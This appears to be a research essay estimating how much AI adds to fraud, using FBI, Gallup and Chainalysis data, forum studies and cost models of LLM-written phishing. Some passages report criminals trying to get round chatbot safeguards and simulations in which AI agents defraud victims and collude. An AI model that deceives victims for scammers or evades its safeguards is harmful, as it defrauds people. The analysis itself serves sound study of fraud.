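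Infosecurity Magazine's *Darcula Phishing as a Service Operation Snares 800,000+ Victims* reports that about 600 criminal groups used Darcula's software and that some had card terminals for processing the stolen details. Nobody has published how many of the 884,000 stolen cards led to a loss. After Darcula shut down, criminals moved to a replacement called Magic Mouse. Red Hot Cyber (2025) reports that they were soon using it to steal at least 650,000 cards a month, about five times Darcula's average.

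### What a second login check can and can't do

A second check, such as a one-time code, is meant to make a stolen password useless by itself. It works less well against deception, because someone who believes a fake login page is real will usually type in the code too, and the criminal can use it on the real site before it expires.

The phishing service Tycoon2FA gave this ability to thousands of criminals. It helped them get into accounts at nearly 100,000 organisations, according to Shadowserver's *Tycoon 2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Disruption*. Passkeys and physical security keys are much harder to phish because they work only on the genuine site's address.

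Even a weak second check can prevent a lot of fraud. European law requires one for many electronic payments within the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the check isn't mandatory and companies often don't use it. Some of that gap probably has other causes, since criminals may prefer to receive money in countries with weaker policing. The benefit was less clear for bank transfers.

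Login checks don't stop fraud when the real customer logs in and approves the payment. The EBA reports that criminals increasingly manipulate people into doing this.

### Refunds, recalls and phone calls

Who bears the loss depends largely on who made the payment. Regulation E covers transfers made by a thief, but a person who sends money to a scammer has authorised the transfer and usually doesn't get the same protection. FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024* reports that bank transfer fraud in the EEA cost €2.2 billion that year, and that customers bore about 85% of it, mainly because criminals had tricked them into paying.

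A bank has a stronger reason to look for suspicious transfers and stop them if it has to refund victims than if customers bear most of the loss.

A bank can sometimes recall a payment it has already sent. The victim's bank, often with the FBI's help, asks the receiving bank to freeze the money. If the criminals have moved it to another account, the FBI can try to have it frozen there. In 2025, the FBI tried to freeze stolen money in 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal, or 58%. It froze 61% of the money in domestic cases, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, and the totals imply about 52% in international cases.

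That success rate doesn't apply to fraud in general. The FBI attempted a recall for fewer than one in 250 of the complaints it received in 2025, and the frozen money equals about 3% of all reported losses. It only takes on cases that meet certain criteria, and these probably include many that victims reported quickly.

Stolen money is easier to recall when criminals reuse an account. In April 2025, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account that the Missouri home buyer had sent money to. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank asked the Oregon bank to check the payment instructions. The instructions were fraudulent, and the Oregon bank recalled the money. The reuse suggests that even a gang stealing millions may have few accounts that can receive such large sums.

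Other gangs seem to have plenty of mules. In some account takeovers, the FBI has seen 50 or more simultaneous transfers from one victim to different accounts at several banks. The banks have to freeze all of those accounts to recover all the money.

Delaying a payment gives people more time to discover a fraud before the money leaves. This should help when someone will soon notice that the money is missing, such as a supplier waiting for a firm to pay an invoice. It would help victims of romance-baiting much less, because most of the investment fraud victims the FBI contacted didn't yet know about the fraud and would probably have let a delayed payment go ahead.

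Firms can also protect themselves by having employees call a supplier, on a number the firm already has, before changing the supplier's bank details. A cloned voice is of little use against this check because the call goes to the real supplier. Arup's employee checked with head office only after sending the money. The success rate of these calls is hard to measure because a firm that prevents a fraud has no loss to report.

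### When victims send the money themselves

In romance-baiting and other investment fraud, the victim logs in, passes every security check and may even assure the bank that the payment is genuine, so the criminals don't need a password. Florêncio and Herley's argument that banks can reverse any transfer a thief makes doesn't apply here.

These payments are also harder to recover. Cryptocurrency accounts for 72% of the payments that investment fraud victims reported to the FBI, while bank transfers account for 86% in business email compromise. Nobody can simply cancel a completed cryptocurrency transfer, so the authorities usually have to trace the money to a company that can freeze it, such as an exchange where people trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Investment fraud causes the largest reported losses overall, but it accounted for only 64 of the 642 recalls the FBI attempted for people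 aged 60 and over.

Some criminals avoid electronic payments. In gold courier scams, the victim hands cash or precious metals to someone who comes to collect them. The FBI received about 725 such complaints in 2025, with losses averaging $430,000.

Criminals still have to turn cryptocurrency into money they can safely spend, but they can now pay specialists to do it. In an analysis published by Asia Times, Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that Chinese-language laundering networks processed $16.1 billion in 2025. That is about a fifth of the $82 billion in cryptocurrency it thinks criminals laundered that year. The true amount is very uncertain. Another tracing company, TRM, puts the networks' total at over $100 billion, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *National security advisory open source reporting on risks posed by digital assets*.

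These networks also launder money from other crimes, such as drug trafficking and hacking, so neither figure measures losses from scams. Chainalysis finds that the networks handle just over 10% of the proceeds of romance-baiting. Their share has grown while criminals have used exchanges less, possibly because exchanges can freeze funds.

These networks have partly solved a problem that Florêncio and Herley thought would limit criminal markets: in 2011, a thief who paid for a service had no way to make the seller deliver it. Launderers now advertise on "guarantee" marketplaces, which publish customer reviews and hold the payment until the work is done. When the messaging service Telegram removed some accounts belonging to Huione, one of the largest of these marketplaces, its vendors continued elsewhere.

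Some launderers openly sell stolen cryptocurrency at a discount of 10–20%, while the password thieves in Florêncio and Herley's account asked for at most 5% of a bank balance, a discount of at least 95%. The difference shows how much of the theft is already complete once a victim has sent cryptocurrency. It doesn't show that laundering has become cheaper, because the seller of stolen cryptocurrency already has the money, whereas a stolen password is only a chance to take it.

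In late 2025, the discount services cleared transfers of more than $10,000 in an average of 1.6 minutes, so a victim who calls the police an hour later may already be too late.

Moving money through ordinary bank accounts still depends on people. Recruits, called mules, rent out their accounts and process the transfers by hand, and one vendor warned that same-day jobs depended on whether mules were available. Many mules know the work is illegal, since the advertisements tell them they will bear the legal consequences. A gang that can find willing mules can therefore pay them instead of deceiving people into doing the work.

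Warning victims before they pay again may be the most promising barrier to investment fraud. The FBI estimates that the warnings it gave in 2025 saved victims $226 million, or about $60,000 each. In one case, it stopped a man from cashing out $750,000 of his retirement savings. The estimate depends on guesses about what victims would otherwise have sent, and it equals only about 3% of that year's reported losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud.

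### Which frauds cash-out still limits

A shortage of mules and a laundering fee affect criminals in different ways. A gang with mules for 100 transfers can make only 100 transfers, however many people it deceives. A gang that sells stolen cryptocurrency at a 20% discount still earns ten times as much from ten times as many victims. The effect of cheaper deception therefore depends on which kind of limit a fraud faces:

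| Fraud | Who makes the payment | Main limits on cash-out | Likely effect of deceiving ten times as many people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from consumers' bank accounts | The thief | Mules and reversed transfers | Losses rise much less than tenfold, unless AI also brings in more mules |
| Theft using card details | The thief | Payment checks and blocked cards | Unclear, because nobody knows how many stolen cards criminals can use |
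| Business email compromise | An employee | Call-backs, recalls and accounts that can take large sums | Losses rise, but probably less than tenfold |
| Romance-baiting and other cryptocurrency investment fraud | The victim | Laundering fees and occasional freezes | Cash-out would allow losses to rise almost tenfold |

A romance-baiting gang is more likely to run short of people skilled at persuading victims to send large sums than of ways to launder the money.

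The difficulty of cashing out therefore limits crimes that depend on stolen passwords much more than it limits the crimes that cost Americans the most. The FBI recorded $360 million in losses from account takeovers in 2025, while investment fraud cost 24 times as much. Part of that gap may exist because banks are good at stopping thieves from emptying accounts. If so, most stolen passwords could still go unused even after a large rise in phishing.

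## How much recorded fraud can be put down to AI

In 2025, the FBI began recording whether a complaint mentions AI. It counted 22,364 such complaints that year (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all reported losses).

| Crime type, 2025 | Complaints that mention AI | Losses | Share of all losses from this crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
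| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake tech or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | $10.3 million | 4.8% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| All, including those not shown | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

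Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the reported losses linked to AI. Some of the best-known uses of AI account for very little. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. AI-linked losses from business email compromise were only slightly more than Arup lost through one fake video call.

Complaints that mention AI have an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. They are also much more likely to concern investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI, so the difference doesn't mean that AI doubles what a scammer can take. The crime types that the FBI lists cover about 13,500 of the complaints that mention AI and $799 million of the losses. That is about 20% more than the $667 million that would have been lost if each complaint had involved the average loss for its crime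 type. Even that gap might exist because people who lose more money write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

### What victims miss, and what they wrongly blame on AI

The label means only that the complaint contains a reference to AI. It doesn't require any evidence that the criminals used it.

Many victims can't tell whether a scammer used AI. If a worker in a scam compound uses ChatGPT to translate messages, the victim just sees good English. Almost nobody in Gressel and colleagues' trial noticed that they were texting an AI. Victims may also differ in how readily they think of AI. People aged 60 and over mentioned it in 1.6% of their complaints to the FBI, compared with 2.7% for people aged 17 or younger. The two groups suffer different crimes, which may explain some of the difference.

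Victims can also mention AI when the criminals didn't use it. A complaint could get the AI label because the victim mentions asking a chatbot for advice afterwards. A fake investment scheme may also promise profits from an "AI trading system" that doesn't exist, and a complaint about it would get the label even if people wrote every message. Such schemes may be one reason why AI appears in 6% of investment complaints but only 0.5% of those about business email compromise. Fake celebrity videos that advertise investments could be another.

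The two kinds of error combine as follows:

**Recorded share = (share of frauds using AI × chance the victim mentions it) + (share not using AI × chance the victim mentions it anyway)**

Suppose criminals used AI in 44% of the frauds, one in 20 of those victims mentioned it, and no other victims mentioned it by mistake. The recorded share would be 2.2%. It would also be 2.2% if criminals used AI in only 2.5% of the frauds, half of those victims mentioned it, and 1% of the other victims mentioned it by mistake. The FBI's count fits both cases, so we can learn very little from it about how common AI is in fraud.

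The FBI points out that victims lost over $8 billion to investment fraud, but only $632 million of that was in complaints that mention AI. It takes this as evidence that many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved. That may well be right, but there would also be a gap like this if most of these frauds didn't use AI.

To measure the losses AI caused, we would have to know which criminals used it and then subtract what their victims would have lost without it. If a scammer uses an LLM to translate a conversation that ordinary translation software could have handled, AI may have caused none of the loss. But an LLM might also help a gang recruit the mule who makes a bank theft possible, and the bank's customer would have no reason to mention AI when reporting the theft. The losses AI caused could therefore be higher or lower than $893 million. The full $20.9 billion doesn't measure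 them either, because it includes all the fraud that would have happened anyway.

### Asking victims about AI directly

Gallup surveyed 5,173 American adults in January and February 2026 for *United States of Scams* (2026). Of these, 472 said that they or someone in their household had lost money to a scam in 2025. Gallup asked them whether the scam had included any of a list of features, and 12% said it had included AI or a deepfake. With a sample of this size, the true share of victims who would say so could be from about 9% to 15%.

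That is more than five times the FBI's 2.2%. The wording probably explains part of the difference, because a person asked about AI may say yes even if they didn't think to mention it in a complaint. The scams also differ. Malek Ash (2026), in *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*, reports that 56% of the scams in Gallup's survey cost the victim $500 or less. According to Gallup, victims told the FTC or federal law enforcement about only 3% of scams that cost under $125, compared with 20% of those that cost $2,000 or more.

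The Gallup survey has the same main problem as the FBI's data, because respondents had to judge for themselves whether the scammer had used AI. The most common feature, found in 40% of the scams, was a website that collected personal or financial information. Someone who buys shoes from a fake shop, for example, can't tell whether an LLM wrote the product descriptions.

Gallup estimates that Americans lost $68 billion to scams in 2025, with a 95% interval of $33 billion to $114 billion. The 12% is a share of scams, and a few very large losses could make the share of money much higher or lower, so 12% of the total, about $8 billion, isn't a reliable estimate of losses to AI scams. Even an accurate figure for losses to scams that seemed to involve AI would include whatever the scammers would have taken without it.

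The survey is more useful as a check on total losses. Even the top of its interval is well below the FTC's high estimate of $195.9 billion for 2024. For that estimate, the FTC assumed that only 6.7% of people with larger losses complain, while Gallup's figures suggest the share is higher. But a survey with 472 cases could easily miss the few people who lose the most.

### Fraud was growing quickly before ChatGPT

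Another approach is to look for a jump in total losses after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The FBI's figures go back far enough for this:

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

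Losses have doubled since 2022, but they grew at a faster percentage rate in the two years before that. Whether the later growth looks unusual depends on how we assume losses would have grown without AI. Between 2020 and 2022, they rose by about $3 billion a year. The actual total for 2025 is $1.4 billion above the roughly $19.5 billion they would have reached if they had kept rising by that amount. If they had instead kept growing by the same percentage each year, they would have reached almost $40 billion, about twice the actual total. The first projection suggests that AI added a little to fraud, and the second implausibly suggests that fraud fell far below its trend when AI arrived. Neither projection is reliable, because both are based on years that include the pandemic.

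In the FBI's data, most of the growth in losses since 2020 came from larger losses per complaint. The number of complaints rose by only 27%, from 791,790 to just over a million, while the average loss rose from about $5,300 to $20,700. A large increase in crude scams should instead produce many more complaints about small sums. But people rarely report small losses, so such an increase could have happened and barely appear in the data.

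Sudden jumps in these records don't always mean that crime has changed. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 23,252 in 2024 and 48,064 in 2025. Much of this 17-fold increase may come from a change in how people report phishing or how the FBI sorts the complaints, rather than from AI. APWG's count of phishing websites barely changed between 2024 and 2025, while these complaints doubled.

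### Crypto scams that buy AI tools

Cryptocurrency payments leave a public record, so it is sometimes possible to see what a scam operation buys. Burns Koven (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, presented such an analysis to a US Senate committee on behalf of Chainalysis. The company looked for payments from scam operations to Chinese-language vendors, many of them on Telegram, that sell face-swapping software, deepfake tools and LLMs. It then compared the operations that had made such payments with the rest:

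| Measure | Linked to an AI vendor | No visible link | Ratio | Type of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 | Mean |
| Revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 | Median |
| Incoming transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 | Mean |

Burns Koven concludes that AI helps scammers deal with more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. INTERPOL's claim that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable may come from the same Chainalysis comparison, since the ratio is identical. If so, the figure measures revenue, not profit, because Chainalysis didn't measure the scammers' costs.

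Dividing daily revenue by daily transfers doesn't give a valid average payment size, because the revenue figure is a median and the transfer figure is a mean. The results are $138 per transfer for the operations linked to an AI vendor and $133 for the others, but they don't show that AI brings in more payments rather than larger ones, a pattern that would fit the argument about scale.

Suppose three operations earn $100, $500 and $30,000 a day from 1, 5 and 60 transfers. The same division, of median revenue ($500) by the mean number of transfers (22), gives about $23 per transfer, although each operation takes at least $100 per transfer. The Chainalysis analysis in Asia Times puts the average payment to a crypto scam in 2025 at $2,764, about 20 times the $138. The published figures show that operations linked to AI vendors receive more transfers, but they do not show whether each transfer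 is larger.

We also can't tell from them whether AI caused the difference, because large operations may be more likely to buy AI tools. For example, 1,000 operations might include 100 large ones that take $5 million each and 900 small ones that take $500,000 each. If AI tools made no difference to anyone's revenue, but 60 of the large operations and 45 of the small ones bought them, the buyers would average $3.1 million and the others $700,000, which is almost exactly the gap Chainalysis found.

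The company's results for other tools make this explanation more likely. According to Burns Koven, scams that buy phishing kits, which are ready-made packages of fake websites, bring in 688 times as much money as regular scams, and those that buy social media accounts in bulk bring in 238 times as much. Asia Times reports that some phishing kits probably cost under $500. If such a kit could make an ordinary scammer 688 times as much money, nearly every scammer would buy one. The scams linked to these tools must therefore mostly be large, professional operations, and the same is probably true of the scams linked to AI. Operations that make more payments also give Chainalysis more chances to spot a link to a vendor.

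There is also an error in the other direction. Burns Koven notes that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which Chainalysis can't see. An operation that pays for ChatGPT by card would therefore count as having no link to an AI vendor. If AI does increase revenue, these hidden users raise the comparison group's average and make the effect look smaller than it is.

### What criminals discuss on forums

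Forums where criminals trade advice provide evidence about AI that doesn't depend on what victims notice. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025 that contained words connected with AI. Many of these threads have little to do with AI, because the search terms included common words such as "model" and "prompt". The researchers used software to sort the threads by topic and analysed 3,203 of them by hand. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

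Hughes and colleagues found plenty of interest in AI but little real innovation. Forum members often asked for free access to "Dark AI", meaning chatbots that sellers advertise as having no safeguards, but hardly anyone described using one successfully. People who appeared to be the developers of one such product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT." Getting around the safeguards of mainstream models also became harder after late 2024, and methods usually stopped working within a week. The researchers conclude that the safeguards make it harder for beginners to use AI for crime on a large scale.

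Beginners also had little need for AI to write code, because they could already copy or buy working scripts. AI coding tools mostly saved time for people who could program, and many of the success stories came from their legal jobs and hobbies.

AI was most common in schemes that earned very little per attempt and already relied on automation. Forum members used it to fill junk websites that make money from advertising, to produce e-books and to run social media bots. Some of these schemes made only a few hundred dollars a week, and most still took a lot of manual work.

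These schemes show that higher volume doesn't always earn more money. From 2024, people who ran junk websites complained that their income was falling, partly because the public were asking chatbots instead of searching the web. They responded by using LLMs to produce even more pages. Some members expected earnings per attempt to fall in fraud too, as more scammers competed for fewer new victims.

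Romance fraud was the closest thing to sustained deception on these forums. Members used AI to answer more people at once, create pictures and clone voices. One described replying with a cloned voice in real time and said it helped people trust the character. But others reported that targets had become more suspicious of automated chat, so conversations with a real person could now sell for more. Hughes and colleagues found no market on the forums for AI services that handle cash-out.

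This silence is hard to interpret. Someone with a profitable method has good reason to keep it secret. But forum members have long sold tools and guides for other methods, so the researchers would have expected to see a market for AI methods if those worked well.

### Why forums and scam compounds look so different

The forum results seem to conflict with the interviews from scam compounds, where AI was an everyday tool, because the two cover different populations. People on the forums tend to work alone or in small groups, often on schemes that earn little. A compound may have hundreds of staff who chat with foreigners all day, so even modest help with translation and replies saves it a lot of work. Hughes and colleagues say their data offer little direct insight into corporate and consumer fraud, where they think more professional groups are the ones using AI. Their study is therefore weak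 evidence about the crimes that cause the largest losses.

The two sources' findings are more alike on what AI does. In both, people mostly use mainstream chatbots to do familiar work faster, and they still supervise the results. This could still let criminals take much more money, without any new kind of fraud, if the time that work took had been limiting them. That seems more likely in a compound, where most of the labour is chatting, than on a forum whose members had already automated nearly everything.

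### What AI developers can see

The companies that make the models have the best evidence that scammers use AI, because they can read what scammers type. For example, OpenAI could see that criminals used its models in the romance-baiting and fake dating scams it reported in 2025 and 2026.

An AI developer can count only the scammers it catches among its own users, so it misses those who run an open model on their own computers. It usually can't see payments either. A list of banned accounts also doesn't show how much the same people would have earned with a human translator instead of AI.

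Hughes and colleagues add that AI companies and security firms generally don't publish the data behind their reports, and security firms have an incentive to present small experiments as major threats. They also discuss an Anthropic report on spies who used its coding assistant to run common, freely available hacking tools on a larger scale, not to invent new ones. According to a rebuttal, many of the attempts failed. The case involves espionage rather than fraud, but it fits the same pattern of AI speeding up existing methods.

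### Data that could isolate AI's effect

Comparing fraud before and after ChatGPT's release isn't enough to show how much of it AI caused. Hughes and colleagues cite one study that made this comparison and found increases in abusive internet addresses and reports of crypto scams. Like the FBI's totals, these figures could have risen for many other reasons.

A better test would follow the same scam operations over time. Chainalysis can see when an operation first pays an AI vendor, so it could compare the operation's revenue before and after that date with the revenue of similar operations that hadn't yet bought AI tools. Suppose the buyers' monthly revenue rises from $1 million to $1.6 million, while the others' rises from $1 million to $1.4 million. The estimated effect of AI would be the buyers' $600,000 increase minus the others' $400,000, or $200,000 a month. This method would remove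 the effect of fixed differences between large and small operations. It could still mislead if gangs buy AI tools just when they are about to expand for other reasons, such as having hired more staff.

Before LLMs, many scammers could write fluent English, but few could write convincing Finnish. If LLMs help scammers by making them fluent, fraud that relies on written conversation should have risen faster after 2022 in countries whose languages few scammers spoke. Fraud that needs little writing, such as copying bank cards, should show no such difference. This test requires countries to have counted fraud the same way for years.

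Scam payments during holidays could show whether AI is replacing workers. Burns Koven reports that since about 2022, payments to romance-baiting scams have fallen noticeably during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday. The scams evidently still depend on people who take time off, who could be managers, money launderers or the staff who chat with victims. If AI took over their work, the dip should shrink from year to year.

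Small changes could also improve fraud records. The FBI could ask every victim the same question about AI each year, and separate scams that used AI from scams that only offered AI as an investment. Gallup could repeat its survey, but it would need to include more victims to detect a modest change, because with 472 cases a rise from 12% to 15% could easily be due to chance.

The most direct evidence may be on computers that police seize from scam compounds. Chat logs, staff lists, software bills and payment records from a single compound would show how many victims each worker handled, and how much those victims paid, before and after the compound adopted AI. Police could also check whether the compound added workers, changed its scripts or moved to richer targets at the same time.

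## An estimate of harm from skill, volume and targeting together

We can't yet tell from fraud records how much AI adds to losses, but we can make a rough estimate because experiments have measured several of the factors separately. Suppose a criminal has $3,000 to spend on phishing university staff and can either pay an expert to write each email or have an LLM do it.

### What $3,000 buys

The times and click rates below come from Czybik and colleagues' experiment at a German university.

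| | Written by an expert | Written by an LLM | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $3,000 | $3,000 | Assumed |
| Time per email | 7 minutes | 45 seconds | Measured |
| Price of that time | $30 an hour | $2 an hour | Assumed |
| Cost per email | $3.50 | $0.03, including web searches | Calculated |
| People approached | 857 | 100,000 | Calculated |
| Click rate | 24.2% | 10.0% | Measured |
| Clicks | 207 | 10,000 | Calculated |

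The LLM gets 48 times as many clicks, even though each of its emails is less than half as likely to work. Its emails could be far worse and still match the expert's total:

**Break-even click rate = expert's click rate × (cost of an LLM email ÷ cost of an expert's email)**

This comes to 24.2% × 0.03 ÷ 3.50, or about 0.2%. The size of the budget makes no difference, because the comparison assumes the same budget for both kinds of email. The expert's click rate comes from only 99 delivered emails, so the true break-even rate could plausibly be from 0.14% to 0.29%. Even the weakest email in the hospital tests, the Outlook password notice, fooled 1.8% of recipients.

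The assumed wage matters more. Heiding and colleagues use a global average of $2.25 an hour for criminals in poorer countries. At that wage, an expert's email costs 26 cents and the break-even rate rises to 2.8%, which is close to the rate for AI emails in some company tests. At the German click rates, the expert would have to work for about 62 cents an hour to match the LLM. Some scam compounds pay less than that, but few of their workers would write as well as a senior phishing researcher.

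### What the comparison leaves out

Heiding and colleagues estimate that sending each email also costs about one cent, which raises the total for an LLM email to four cents. The $3,000 then covers 75,000 people and brings in about 7,500 clicks.

Someone also has to build the software. Heiding and colleagues estimate that their own tool took 260 hours to build, worth $16,120 at an engineer's wage, which is more than five times the whole $3,000 budget. A criminal with that budget would have to rent or copy a tool. If that took half the money, the rest would still pay for 37,500 emails, which would get about 3,750 clicks, 18 times the expert's total.

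Filters could do more to close the gap, since the German experiment bypassed them. If filters stopped about 97% of the LLM's 75,000 emails and none of the expert's, the two would tie. That rate would be hard to reach by filtering on wording alone, though filters stopped an even larger share of the Storm network's spam in 2008, when it could be identified by the computers that sent it.

The criminal also needs enough people to write to. Only 51.8% of the German university's staff had public information linked to their addresses, so finding 75,000 such people would take about 19 universities of the same size.

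If addresses are plentiful, personalised emails may not be the best use of the money. A generic email costs almost nothing to write, so the criminal could send 300,000 at one cent each. Generic emails got a 5.9% click rate from people with public information, and at that rate they would bring in nearly 18,000 clicks, more than twice as many as the personalised ones. With only 75,000 addresses, generic emails would get about 4,400 clicks and personalised emails 7,500. Personalising helps most when the criminal is running out of people to contact, or when filters would block a message sent in bulk.

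### From clicks to losses

To turn clicks into losses, we need a low, middle and high value for each factor. Some of these have much better evidence behind them than others:

- **People approached** depends on measured costs. Heiding and colleagues spent five cents per email, including sending, which would cover 60,000 people. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* puts the cost of writing an email at 0.2 to 0.4 cents. Adding a cent for sending to the lower figure gives 250,000 people. The middle value is the 75,000 calculated above.
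- **Share reached** is mostly assumed. The high value, 96%, is the share of LLM spear phishing emails that arrived in Germany with the filter open. The 5% and 50% are guesses.
- **Share who click** is measured, but in different places. The low value is Hoxhunt's lowest result for AI emails, the middle one is the German result per delivered email, and the high one assumes that the LLM writes as well as the German expert.
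- **Share of clickers who pay** is borrowed. The values are the marketing conversion rates that Heiding and colleagues used.
- **Average loss** comes from industry estimates and complaints. The low value is the $136 that Heiding and colleagues assume a criminal makes from a successful phish. The middle and high values are the FBI's average losses per complaint for phishing and for business email compromise.

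With every factor at its middle value, 37,500 emails arrive, 3,900 people click and about 92 of them pay. They lose roughly $104,000 in total. The last two columns show how that total changes when only one factor moves from its middle value.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Total loss at low value | Total loss at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People approached | 60,000 | 75,000 | 250,000 | $83,000 | $345,000 |
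| Share reached | 5% | 50% | 96% | $10,000 | $199,000 |
| Share who click | 2.1% | 10.4% | 24.2% | $21,000 | $241,000 |
| Share of clickers who pay | 0.6% | 2.35% | 7.9% | $26,000 | $348,000 |
| Average loss | $136 | $1,130 | $123,000 | $12,000 | $11.3 million |

The average loss changes the estimate most, by a factor of about 900. Most of that range comes from switching from ordinary phishing to a crime in which the victim can send a company's money. For ordinary phishing alone, the average loss stays between $136 and $1,130, and the share of emails that arrive changes the estimate most. That share is also the factor with the least evidence behind it.

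The campaign causes $51 in losses if every factor takes its low value, and $564 million if every factor takes its high value. In the low case, the criminal gets back almost none of the $3,000. The high figure is almost a fifth of all the business email compromise losses reported to the FBI in 2025, from a budget that thousands of criminals could afford. But the high values can't all be right together, because most people who click on a phishing email couldn't send anyone $123,000, and those who could are probably less likely to pay.

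At the middle values, the expert's 857 emails would lead to two or three victims and about $2,750 in losses, less than the emails cost to write. Writing skilled emails by hand is therefore worthwhile only against victims who have much more to lose, as Herley argued in 2010.

The estimate also suggests a limit to what volume alone can do. Causing $1 billion in losses at the middle values would take about 9,700 of these campaigns. Together they would have to approach 724 million people with public information online, though in practice they would approach many of the same people more than once. At $123,000 each, about 8,100 victims would be enough. Choosing targets who control large sums can therefore matter about as much as the savings from automation. The average loss is about 109 times larger for business email compromise than for phishing, while an LLM cuts the cost of writing an email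 by a factor of 117. Going from crude to expert writing raises clicks by only three to five times, or perhaps ten. The evidence for the targeting factor is weaker than for the automation factor, because nobody has shown that an AI can find people who lose 109 times as much.

### Other estimates of AI-enabled fraud

Heiding and colleagues built a similar model but measured profit per hour of the criminal's time. Using the middle conversion rate and the global average wage, they estimate that a fully automated campaign earns $98 an hour and a human expert $1.20. Since the two got almost the same click rate, each email brings in about $1.70 either way. Nearly all of the difference comes from speed, because the criminal can send 60 automated emails in the hour it takes an expert to write two.

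In the same model, having a person check the AI's emails lowers the profit to about $40 an hour, because the checking takes more than three minutes per email and raises the click rate only slightly.

Heiding and colleagues calculate that a criminal who builds the tool from scratch would need to target 9,878 people to recover the cost. This assumes a click rate of 54%, measured in volunteers who were expecting emails. With the 10% click rate from the German university, the number rises to about 69,000. If their lowest conversion rate also applied, the criminal would never recover the cost, because each email would bring in about eight cents and cost nearly nine. They say their model probably makes phishing look too profitable because it leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

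Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. They estimated the expected harm from each by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. AI available in late 2025 increased expected harm most in the scenario where an amateur with at most $1,000 phishes a small organisation and changes the details on a genuine invoice.

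Their model accounts for new criminals whom AI may attract, which the $3,000 estimate does not. It also gives less weight to the number of attempts per criminal. This was never the biggest reason for the increase in harm, partly because more attempts raise the risk of getting caught and require more infrastructure.

These results are weak evidence, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates for the phishing scenario by playing five different experts, and one human expert then checked them for implausible values. The model's inputs were scores on hacking tests, which don't measure how well an AI deceives people. When Murray and colleagues compared Claude with nine human experts on one ransomware scenario, Claude's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. The small role of volume could therefore partly reflect how Claude makes estimates.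 Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

*When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) simulates fraud on a social network where AI agents play both criminals and victims. More capable models generally defrauded more of the victims they talked to. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 60.2% of its conversations, about as often as another strong model, but did much more damage across the network because it promoted its scams in public and used accomplices to spread them. Simulated victims may be much easier or harder to fool than people, so the percentages are a poor guide to real losses. But the simulation shows that two equally persuasive systems can cause very different amounts of harm if one reaches more people.

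### Where volume can't replace skill

All these calculations assume that the criminal can move on to someone else after a failure. Volume helps much less when the criminal must deceive one particular person.

Squire's simulated marketplace scams show how much a target's caution can matter. Ten models from late 2026 played sellers who asked for a delivery fee in advance, and each model also played four kinds of buyer. When the model playing the seller went along with the scam, the three less suspicious buyers paid in 87–92% of conversations. The fourth, a guarded buyer who wanted evidence that the seller was a real, findable person, paid in 21%.

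The differences between sellers were also much larger with the guarded buyer. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 both got paid in at least 97% of their conversations with each of the other three buyers. With the guarded buyer, GLM-5.3 got paid in 40% and Qwen3.8 in 3%. Each model also played the buyer it was selling to, so Qwen3.8 may have been a tougher buyer rather than a weaker seller. If the gap does reflect skill, a criminal using Qwen3.8 could make up for it by approaching 12 times as many guarded buyers, but that wouldn't help a criminal who wanted to deceive one particular person.

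Trying again with the same person doesn't solve this problem if a failed attempt can put them on their guard. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and a the chance that a failed attempt alerts the target for good. With unlimited attempts:

**Chance of ever succeeding = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × a)**

Suppose a is 30%. A crude scammer with a 1% chance per attempt will eventually succeed only 3.3% of the time, however many messages they send. A skilled one with a 20% chance per attempt is about six times as likely to succeed on the first try as the crude one is to ever succeed, and eventually succeeds 45% of the time.

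Skill matters even more when a payment needs several approvals. Suppose 1,000 firms could each send $1 million, but only if three people independently approve the payment. A crude scammer has a 10% chance of fooling each person, and a skilled one has a 50% chance. A failed attempt alerts the firm, so each scammer gets one try per firm.

| | Crude scammer | Skilled scammer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of fooling one person | 10% | 50% |
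| Chance of fooling all three | 0.1% | 12.5% |
| Firms approached | 1,000 | 50 |
| Expected successes | 1 | 6.25 |
| Expected loss | $1 million | $6.25 million |

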